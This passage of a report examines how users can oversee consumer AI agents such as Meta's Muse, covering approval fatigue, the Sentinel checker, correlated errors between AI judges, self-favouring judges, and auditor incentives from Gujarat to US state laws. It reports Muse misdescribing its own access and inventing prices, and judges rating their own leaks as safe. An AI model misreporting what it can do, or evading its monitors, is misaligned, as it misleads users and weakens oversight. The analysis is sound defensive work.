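Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, accused Muse of reading private chats from the Messages app on his Mac. Meta conceded that Muse had misdescribed its access. The false description is a separate problem from the access itself, because a user who doesn't know that an agent can read her messages has no reason to disconnect it.

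Meta's British announcement includes a short check-up for users, and one step is to ask Muse what it can access. As Aten's case shows, Muse's answer is not enough, because a language model produces a plausible description of its permissions that may differ from its actual permissions. Ruth should instead check the settings on her phone and computer and the list of connected apps in her email account, which don't depend on Muse's description.

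Other employees received information they could not explain. In November, one man's regular update about tides and fishing weather ended with the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account. He had never shared his bank details with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared it was sending him someone else's information. Colleagues reported messages about childcare requests they had not made and products they had not ordered.

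Roberts said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, information Muse had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were real. In late September, a member of the Meta team behind Muse had attributed a similar report to a temporary glitch and said it was fixed the same day. The fishing message arrived more than a month later, so either the fix was incomplete or the message had another cause.

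If Muse leaked a real balance, it failed to keep users' data separate, and Meta should warn the other customer. If Muse invented the balance, nobody's privacy suffered, but users have reason to doubt what it tells them about their own accounts. An investigator could tell which happened by searching other users' data for the same pair of balances. Only Meta could run that search, and it would benefit from finding that Muse invented the balance.

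Muse also told employees about transactions that had never taken place and invented prices for things they did buy, which cost them money. Invented prices are especially dangerous in a system that relies on approvals. If Muse tells Ruth that the atlas costs $35 when the shop charges $85, she may consider the purchase carefully before approving it and still pay $50 more than she agreed to. The approval screen should take the price from the shop's checkout page. Even better, the single-use card could refuse any charge above the amount she approved, which would protect her even if the screen showed the wrong price.

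A human overseer also needs records that the agent did not write. If Helen checks Ruth's agent once a month, she could start by comparing the bank statement with the audit trail. A payment that appears only on the statement might be a purchase the agent didn't record, and one that appears only in the audit trail might never have happened. Instinct's purchase with store credit would not have appeared on a bank statement, so Helen would also need the order history from the few shops where Ruth has a balance.

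Financial transactions are easier to check than emails or phone calls. To check the agent's emails, Helen could compare its record with the "sent" folder, but she would also see Ruth's own emails unless the email service could separate them. Phone calls are harder still, because the only transcript may come from the provider. For calls that change a contract, she could look for the other company's written confirmation.

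All of Muse's outgoing traffic passes through the Sentinel, so the Sentinel could also log the destination, time and type of each action without relying on Muse's explanation. This audit trail would deserve more trust than one that Muse writes. But Meta controls both programs, so Helen should still compare the Sentinel's log with an outside source when a large sum is involved.

### Approval fatigue

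Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval requests when they arrive too often. Almost every request is harmless, so a user who taps "yes" without reading usually saves time and loses nothing. By the time a harmful request appears, she may no longer notice that it is different.

Suppose Muse asks Ruth for approval fifteen times a day, and three of the 450 requests she gets in a month are mistakes. If she spends twenty seconds on each request, she spends two and a half hours a month on approvals and perhaps catches all three mistakes. If she gets tired and reads only one request in five, chosen roughly at random, she will catch fewer than one on average.

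Now suppose she gives standing permission for the 400 most routine actions, so Muse asks her about only fifty. If two of the three mistakes are among those fifty and she reads every request, she catches both in about seventeen minutes a month. She has less formal control but catches more mistakes. This depends on the system choosing the right fifty. If it asks about calendar entries but lets messages containing her address go out without her approval, she will catch no mistakes, however carefully she reads.

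Muse leaves much of that choice to the user, who can set how often it checks with her, and an irritated user can easily choose badly. After the tenth request of the day about a piano sale, "always allow" is the quickest way to stop the interruptions, and Robb's case shows what such a permission can release. A temporary permission covering one buyer for one afternoon would give almost the same relief.

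Muse's suggestions may make the problem worse. *Extended musings on Meta Muse, the agentic AI*, a review in Wallpaper*, describes a stream of notifications about emails that the reviewer would otherwise have ignored or deleted. These were mostly suggestions rather than approval requests, and one reviewer's experience is weak evidence about millions of users. Still, someone who dismisses suggestions all day may treat approval requests the same way, so the two should at least look different on screen.

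Meta could measure whether users read requests by timing how long they take to approve them. If most people approve a $200 purchase within a second of opening the request, they can't have read it. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because users should approve most requests from a well-behaved agent. Meta could also check how often users later return or dispute purchases they approved. It does not appear to have published approval times or return and dispute rates for Muse.

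Adding a second person does not necessarily help. If both Ruth and Helen must approve each purchase, Ruth may tap "yes" because she expects Helen to check it, while Helen assumes that Ruth wanted it. As with alerts, Helen would be more useful if only a few requests reached her.

### The Sentinel as an overseer

The Sentinel checks actions before they take effect. It does this part of an overseer's job better than any relative could, because it can check thousands a day without tiring. Sheasha says that Muse cannot override it.

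Its veto is narrower than Helen's, however. When Paul proposes a loan, she must ask whether it is good for Sam. The Sentinel mainly checks whether Ruth has authorised an action and how risky it is. It doesn't judge whether Muse is using her permissions well, so if Muse offers her the atlas for $38 and another shop sells it for $29, the Sentinel has no obvious reason to block the purchase.

The fee that businesses will pay Meta on Muse's transactions gives Meta a financial interest in some of the actions the Sentinel approves, so a stricter Sentinel could reduce Meta's revenue. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had already said at the launch that Muse carried no advertising but that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. No evidence shows that this financial interest has affected the Sentinel's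 decisions. Ponder, the protector in the McLean case, had a comparable conflict of interest.

Meta has not shown that the Sentinel has the power to remove Muse. The Sentinel can refuse a suspicious request, but Muse can presumably try again in another form. A human protector who had refused five improper loans in a week would start to think about replacing the trustee. The Sentinel could have a limited version of this power. For example, after blocking several attempts to contact unfamiliar accounts, it could pause everything Muse does except paying essential bills, and tell both Ruth and Helen why.

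Meta has not shown that the Sentinel can amend Muse's mandate. The user can, and she can also open the text file that sets Muse's personality and attitudes, which Wallpaper* calls its "soul". Muse can do more than an employee with fixed instructions. According to Sheasha, it edits itself, builds its own tools and can write connectors to services that Meta has not linked. "It isn't really limited in what it can do," Shah told Engadget (*Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*).

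Meta advises users to grant Muse only the access they are comfortable with, but Muse can still ask them for more. If Paul kept asking Ruth for more freedom over the trust, she would want Helen's opinion before she agreed. A user could similarly require the overseer's consent to any extra permission her agent requests. A competent user could still overrule the overseer, but she would have to do so deliberately.

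The final limitation is that Meta builds and updates both Muse and the Sentinel. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October Meta announced plans to put a new model into Muse and recommended that people confirm irreversible actions. Such a model may make fewer mistakes, but it may also send requests the Sentinel's designers did not expect. Meta could change the Sentinel at the same time, and Ruth might not notice either change. If the two programs used similar models, they might make the same errors.

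Mark Zuckerberg has cited Muse's protections in rejecting calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have reason to build safe products because they need consumers' trust and want to avoid legal trouble. This argument has some merit. Meta found the virtual machine flaws itself, worked hard to repair them and offers large rewards for finding more. A public disaster could drive away users who have only just given it their email. But harm to one user, such as an unwanted Airbnb booking, is unlikely to drive many others away, and Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what it does. Commercial pressure can also work against safety, and if Koebler's source is right that Meta's teams had to avoid delaying the launch, it did so here.

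A more independent arrangement would keep the Sentinel and put a person or organisation outside Meta above it. Like any overseer, they would need notice of updates and the power to freeze the agent. They would also need to read the Sentinel's log, but not to approve each purchase.

### The Confidential VM and the promised audits

Meta has promised a version of Muse that would limit Meta's own access to users' virtual machines. The company's policies currently forbid it to look inside them, but SiliconANGLE reports that it technically could. In the planned Confidential VM, Meta would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. The machine would run in a trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to hide data even from the company operating the computer.

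At the September launch, Meta said that the Confidential VM would arrive "later this year". On 5 October, The Blaze's *This cute new personal assistant can help run your life* (2026) described it as still to come. Meta did not mention it in the British announcement in November, and does not seem to have released it by early December. Until Meta releases it, users have only the company's word that it will not look. The Next Web points out that a company can revoke such a commitment.

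Meta also promised to publish the design and submit it to independent security audits, but gave no timetable. No audit results seem to have appeared. An audit could test whether the encryption works and whether Meta really has no copy of the key, but it would need a wider scope to show whether the Sentinel asks for approval at the right times or whether Muse favours shops that pay Meta.

Stronger privacy would also make some oversight harder. If Meta couldn't look inside the machines, it couldn't search other users' data to check whether a stray bank balance was real. It would have to rely on users who agreed to share their records. Helen couldn't get Ruth's records from Meta either.

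Ruth needs a plan for who can use the key if she can't. If she had a stroke and nobody else could unlock her machine, Helen might be unable to see which bills Muse was still paying or what it had promised in Ruth's name. If Ruth gave Helen a full copy of the key, Helen could read everything at any time. Ruth could instead split the key between Helen and her daughter Anna, so that they could open the machine only together, and write down in advance when they may do so. Or Meta could let Ruth create a second key that opens the payment record and the pause control but leaves her letters encrypted.

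## Whether one AI model can check another independently

If Ruth's agent takes 1,000 actions in a month, a second AI model could read each one before it takes effect, probably for much less than a professional overseer would charge. But the second model adds little protection if it approves the agent's mistakes, and two models can overlook the same problems even when competing companies built them.

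An overseer can be independent of an agent in its ownership or in its errors. It is independent in ownership if the agent's provider does not control it or profit when it is lenient, and independent in its errors if it and the agent tend to make mistakes on different actions. Meta owns the Sentinel, but any fixed rules in the Sentinel could still catch Muse's errors. A rival company's overseer would have no reason to protect Meta's revenue, but it might repeat Muse's errors if it ran on a similar model.

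### What shared errors do to a second check

Suppose the agent gets an action wrong with probability p, and the overseer misjudges an action with probability q. If these errors are unrelated, both happen on the same action with probability pq. If they tend to coincide, the correlation r measures how strongly. It equals the extra probability of a joint error, beyond pq, divided by √(p(1−p)q(1−q)). The probability that both err is therefore:

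pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If p = q = 0.02, each errs on one action in fifty. With r = 0, both err on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of actions, or 0.04%. With r = 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.0196 = 0.0098, for a total of about 1%. In 1,000 actions, the agent makes 20 mistakes on average. The overseer misses fewer than one of them if its errors are unrelated to the agent's, but about ten if r is 0.5. These inputs are invented to illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real agent.

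More accurate models would not remove the problem. If both error rates fell to 1% and r stayed at 0.5, the agent would make half as many mistakes, but the overseer would still miss about half of them. This is because r is roughly the share of the agent's mistakes that the overseer misses when the two error rates are equal and small.

### Two large tests of shared errors

Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will usually agree because both are right, so agreement is poor evidence of shared weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues instead counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

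One study compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Each Helm question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would have chosen the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 12.7% by chance.

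When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, but only by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A user therefore cannot tell from the makers' names whether two models are independent.

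Some of this agreement may be harmless. A question can have one wrong option that is nearly right, and good models will tend to choose it. If the answer key contains a mistake, two models that both give the correct answer will appear to share an error.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judging model had made the same mistake. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. An overseer weaker than the agent might similarly stop good actions because it would have chosen differently.

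Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for chance in another way. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares two models' agreement with that of two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 90% on average, and every question has four options. Unrelated models would agree on the right answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and on the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 3), so chance agreement is 81.3%. If the two models actually agree 90% of the time, CAPA is 0.087 ÷ 0.187, or about 0.46. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and one is the maximum. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model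 gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its CAPA score with each judge. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen model, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. A judge need not be biased towards related models for this to happen, because if it shares a model's false belief, it will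 mistake the resulting wrong answer for a correct one.

The same team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. This is a correlation across existing models, and Goel and colleagues do not claim to have explained it. Still, it gives no reason to expect better models to be more independent overseers.

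### What newer models add

Two studies from 2026 report the kind of correlation that the formula needs for r. CAPA and the 60% match rate on Helm measure other things, so neither can be used as r.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair of sentences, and the majority's label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but Kohli estimated that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

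With that correlation, nine models provide as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models could never raise that figure above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so Ruth would gain little from a large panel of AI overseers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three of this year's strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two responses was better in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The study also tested three Gemini models. The correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models, so changing supplier made almost no difference to how correlated the errors were.

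Changing supplier helped more in another test. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels in online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Some judges differed only in their prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, when they paired a leading model with a small open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. The table shows what that trade-off could mean for an agent that makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 actions. The correlations of 0.56 and 0.07 and the small models' 34% error rate in the last row come from research. The other inputs are invented.

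| Overseer | Overseer's error rate (q) | Correlation (r) | Agent's mistakes it misses | Good actions it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with unrelated errors | 2% | 0 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Accurate, with strongly shared errors | 2% | 0.56 | 11 | 9 |
| Less accurate, with few shared errors | 10% | 0.07 | 5 | 95 |
| Inaccurate, with few shared errors | 34% | 0.07 | 11 | 329 |

The overseer with a 10% error rate misses less than half as many mistakes as the accurate one with strongly shared errors. But it also stops 95 good actions, and if each became an approval request, Ruth would soon stop reading them. With a 34% error rate, the overseer misses as many mistakes as the accurate one with strongly shared errors, and it stops a third of the agent's good actions. A user should therefore look for an overseer with weaknesses that differ from the agent's, but only among models that are good at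 the job.

### Models that judge their own work

A provider could save money by using the same model as both agent and overseer. The overseer would then share all the agent's blind spots, and it might also judge its own model's work too leniently.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether AI models favour their own answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. This comparison matters because a model that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. A Qwen model showed the bias even though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so an overseer that doesn't know which model it is checking may still favour a style or line of reasoning like its own.

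The evidence on favouritism between related models is less consistent. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. All favoured their own output, and nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models also showed a preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges gave their smaller relatives win rates 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points higher than the other judges did, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. A model's preference for its own work seems better established than any preference for its relatives' work, so shared errors are the more reliable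 reason to avoid using two models from one family.

Leniency also appears when models judge their own actions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) examined 318 runs in which a model on the judging panel had also been the agent. In every run where removing that model's vote changed the panel's verdict, the verdict changed from safe to misaligned.

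How the provider presents an action to the overseer can make this worse. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same code and computer actions in different settings. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when it appeared in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but zero when the leak appeared to be its own action.

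Simply telling a model that it had written something did not have this effect, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably remove the bias. A provider that must use one model for both jobs should at least have it check each action in a fresh conversation. The provider should also test the overseer on actions the same model has just taken, because Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when the actions came from another source. A test that used only prepared examples could therefore make the overseer look safer than it is.

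### From test questions to an agent's actions

Most of these measurements come from questions with one accepted answer or from choices between two responses. They show that different companies' models often share errors, so a provider should have to demonstrate that an overseer is independent rather than assume it. They do not give the value of r for Ruth's agent.

The correlation could be higher or lower when a model checks actions. An overseer that sees only a payee, an amount and a fixed limit has an easier job than the agent that had to find the right bill, and may avoid the agent's mistakes. But both models may lack the same fact about Ruth, for example that she cancelled her order with the roofer by telephone. Outsiders also write some of what an agent reads, and a fraudster can look for wording that deceives several popular models at once.

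The missing telephone call shows that an overseer needs different evidence as well as a different model. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. It simulated 2,880 situations in which an agent proposed a change to a computer system, such as altering someone's access rights, and two checks had to approve it. In some, the record the agent had read was out of date. The study varied whether the second check used a different model, a different source of information or both.

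When two different models relied on the same source as the agent, they approved 62.9% of the unsafe proposals. When the second model used an independent source, the figure fell to 22.9%. Overall, changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by 11.3 points.

The study used small models that run on a local computer, and the result did not recur in a further test on financial documents. One of the models wrongly approved 37% of unsafe proposals when it read the independent record, down from 75% when it read the shared one, but it also wrongly rejected 27% of safe proposals, up from 12%.

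The principle suits household payments well. If a fraudster emails Ruth new bank details for her roofer, a second model that reads the same email may also miss the fraud. A model that checks the new payment only against the bank's records of earlier payments to the roofer would detect that the account has changed. This check could catch the fraud even if it used the same model as the agent.

A fact can also change after the check. Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed facts after approval in a small working system, and the earlier approvals failed to prevent unsafe changes. When the system rechecked every condition at the moment it made the change, no unsafe change occurred in 216 trials. A bank should therefore check the payee and the amount again as it sends a payment.

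Where ordinary code can check what an agent did, it may also be more accurate than an AI overseer. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both kinds of checker with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks carried out by agents. The coded checks agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and the AI judge agreed with them on 95. The code could read the application's state directly, whereas the AI judge had to infer it from a record of the agent's actions. An AI overseer is still more useful for judging what a message means.

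A provider could measure r for its own agent by giving the agent and the overseer a set of realistic tasks, having people identify the harmful actions, and counting how many the overseer approved. The test would have to be large to give a precise estimate. If it produced 20 harmful actions and the overseer missed half, the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Narrowing that range to between 45% and 55% would take around 400 harmful actions, and an agent that errs 2% of the time would need 20,000 tasks to produce them. Deliberately difficult tasks would produce them sooner, but the result might not apply to everyday tasks such as handling bills and emails.

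### Guardian agents for companies

Companies that use agents can already buy AI systems to supervise them. Gartner (2025), a firm that sells technology research and advice, calls these systems "guardian agents" and describes three types:

- Reviewers check what an AI system writes for accuracy and acceptable use.
- Monitors track what agents do, so that a person or another AI system can follow up.
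- Protectors adjust or block agents' actions and permissions while the agents are working.

A protector in this sense can veto and has some power to amend. An AI monitor resembles the human monitor a New Yorker can name in a power of attorney, except that it can read the record continuously. Gartner's description does not mention replacing an agent, so the company would presumably still make that decision.

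Gartner also argues, in its February 2026 market guide, that large companies will need guardian agents that are independent of the platforms they supervise, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) by Orchid Security. Orchid sells security for AI agents, so it gains if readers agree. Orchid explains that agents work across many services, while a cloud provider can supervise them only within its own. A separate layer could apply the same rules everywhere.

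This is a good argument about coverage, but it does not show that the guardian's errors are independent of the agent's. A guardian from a separate company might run on the same model as the agent, or on one with similar weaknesses. A buyer should ask the seller which model the guardian uses and what information it gets from sources other than the agent. Separate ownership also does not settle who pays the guardian's maker or what the payer might want in return.

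Gartner's forecasts deserve caution because the firm earns money by advising companies on such purchases. It predicted that guardian agents would make up at least 10% to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. It also expects that by 2029 they will let more than 70% of companies drop about half of the older security systems protecting their agents' activities (IT Brew, 2026). Neither prediction is evidence that guardian agents work. The February guide described most deployments as prototypes or pilots, although some advanced organisations were already using early versions.

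It is unclear whether a consumer can buy an equivalent. Gartner's advice is for chief information officers and security and AI leaders, who have options that Ruth lacks. One common design is a gateway, which inspects an agent's requests before passing them on. A company can require its agents to send everything through one, though The Hacker News article warns that a gateway has no effect on requests that bypass it. Muse's requests leave from Meta's cloud, so an outside overseer could stop them there only if Meta let it. Without Meta's help, Ruth could still give an outside program read-only access to her bank statements and sent emails. The program could warn her about a strange payment, but usually only after Muse had made it.

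## Who chooses and pays the overseer

Whoever pays a company to oversee Ruth's agent may prefer a lenient check to a careful one. Four economists measured the effect of this kind of conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing how factories chose and paid their pollution auditors.

### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, take air and water samples, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

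The rules included some protection against capture. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a factory could shop around for a lenient auditor, and an auditor known to be strict would struggle to find clients.

Judging by their prices, many auditors probably did little work and skipped some of the samples. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200 at the time), and factories that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

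### What the trial changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. A lottery placed 233 of them in a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
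- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges could not audit these factories themselves, so they had no business to win from them.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

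Nine of 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both systems at once. The researchers could therefore compare the same firm's reports under two sets of incentives.

### False reports and pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of factories under the old system. They found that auditors there had falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit in 29% of cases, often by recording a figure just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which implies that auditors still made them in roughly 6% of cases.

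The researchers also found the improvement when they compared the same firms across both systems, so the result cannot be due only to honest firms being more willing to join the new system. Many of the same people seem to have reported more truthfully when the factory no longer chose and paid them.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the factories' emissions. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

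The regulator adopted part of the new system in 2015, when it issued guidelines requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. All four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.

This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can change what they report, but it comes from small and medium-sized factories in one Indian state. Duflo and colleagues warn that other industries might respond differently. They also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the trial did not show who would finance such a fund permanently.

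### Why no single element gets the credit

Every factory in the new system got all four elements, so the trial measured only their combined effect. Fully separating the effects would have required 16 groups, one for each combination. With 473 factories, each group would have had about 30, probably too few for precise estimates.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the elements also depended on one another. With higher fees but no re-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and filed the same reports. The old fees would not have covered the sampling, even with random assignment. Re-checks alone would have left auditors competing for business from factories that wanted leniency.

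The study found some evidence that accuracy pay improved reporting further in the second year. That evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomly assign accuracy pay among auditors under the new system.

It is therefore risky to copy only the cheapest element when designing an overseer's pay. A provider could advertise "randomly assigned overseers" but pay them too little to cover reading the records.

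### The Illinois and California audit laws

Three American state laws from 2026 deal with independent audits of AI companies. Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July and became the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the other two on 9 September. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert AI auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors.

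The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an auditor from 1 January 2028. It applies to those that train the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. The act has no rule on dismissing an auditor, so the developer can presumably hire a different one the following year.

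California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It doesn't require anyone to hire one. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company being assessed may pay these organisations "reasonable market rates", but the payment terms can't depend on the results. The organisations must also be free of the company's control. The agency must write procedures for withdrawing a designation, for example because of a conflict of interest.

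AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on conflicts. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though an ordinary audit fee doesn't count. It also may not evaluate its own work or assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

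Individual auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit but may do so the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the auditor's role | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the trial | Factory | Factory | Factory, by hiring another; regulator, by striking the auditor off | Very little oversight |
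| Gujarat trial | Researchers, by lottery | Central fund | Not the factory | 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No rule; presumably the developer | None required |
| California SB 813 | No rule; presumably the company | Company may pay | No rule for the company; state can withdraw the designation | None required |
| California AB 1405 | No rule; presumably the client | Client may pay | No rule for the client; state can strike the auditor off | None required, but the state can investigate complaints |

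All three laws therefore resemble Gujarat's old system more than the one that worked. They forbid a company from agreeing to pay an auditor more for a good result, or at least treat such a deal as a conflict of interest, but an auditor can still hope that a mild report will bring next year's contract. California's reference to market rates adds little protection, since Gujarat's market rate was too low to cover the cost of the work.

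Illinois requires the developer to publish the auditor's report within 30 days, so outside experts can criticise careless work. However, the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, and could be tempted to redact too much. The act fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but sets no fine for an auditor who does a poor job.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers another reason to seek a lenient auditor. If a user sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the user proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The legislature dropped that presumption.

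### What supporters and critics say

The Illinois bill's sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reports that Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored California's SB 813, argued that the state had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

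At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. This account comes from Citizen Portal, a weak source. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so the comparison suggests that audits arranged this way can be useful, but it doesn't show that they are free of capture.

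The California Chamber of Commerce called the same draft "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and a way to judge auditors' quality. It warned that a register without clear standards would cause distrust. The final law partly allows for this problem, since it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist.

The Chamber's objection also applies to re-checks. Gujarat's colleges could show that an auditor was wrong because they measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditor. If two AI auditors disagree about whether a company manages its risks well, a third opinion may not show which of them was careless.

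In Illinois, the audit requirement remained contentious among some industry groups, according to FMG Law. Lawmakers amended the bill after hearing concerns from Senate Republicans, the AI company Anthropic and others. The X Radio reports that the amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the contents of an audit, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

None of these laws gives Ruth an overseer. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own plan for catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could pass that audit even if its agent paid Ruth's roofer three times. The California laws also concern companies' systems and controls, so Helen would presumably not have to register before checking her friend's payments.

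### If the provider pays

No experiment seems to have compared ways of paying an agent's overseer, so the likely biases have to be inferred from the Gujarat trial and from each payer's interests.

An overseer paid by the provider has an incentive to be lenient towards it. Suppose Meta pays a firm $2 a month for each of 500,000 Muse users it oversees. The contract is worth $12 million a year, while losing one dissatisfied user would cost the firm $24 a year. The firm would have reason to overlook errors that embarrass Meta, requests for wider access, and purchases from shops that pay Meta a fee. Banning result-based pay would not solve this, because Meta could still decline to renew the contract.

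The provider could still pay the overseer if another person or body chose it and had the sole power to dismiss it. AB 1405's rule against auditors evaluating their own work would also help. A company that Meta pays to set up Ruth's permissions should not later judge whether those permissions were too wide.

Referrals can also tie an overseer to the agent's maker. If Ruth pays the overseer herself but finds it on a list of "recommended overseers" in Muse's app, the overseer still depends on Meta for new customers. Ponder, the protector in the McLean case, had a similar tie to trustees who had sent him clients.

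### If the user pays

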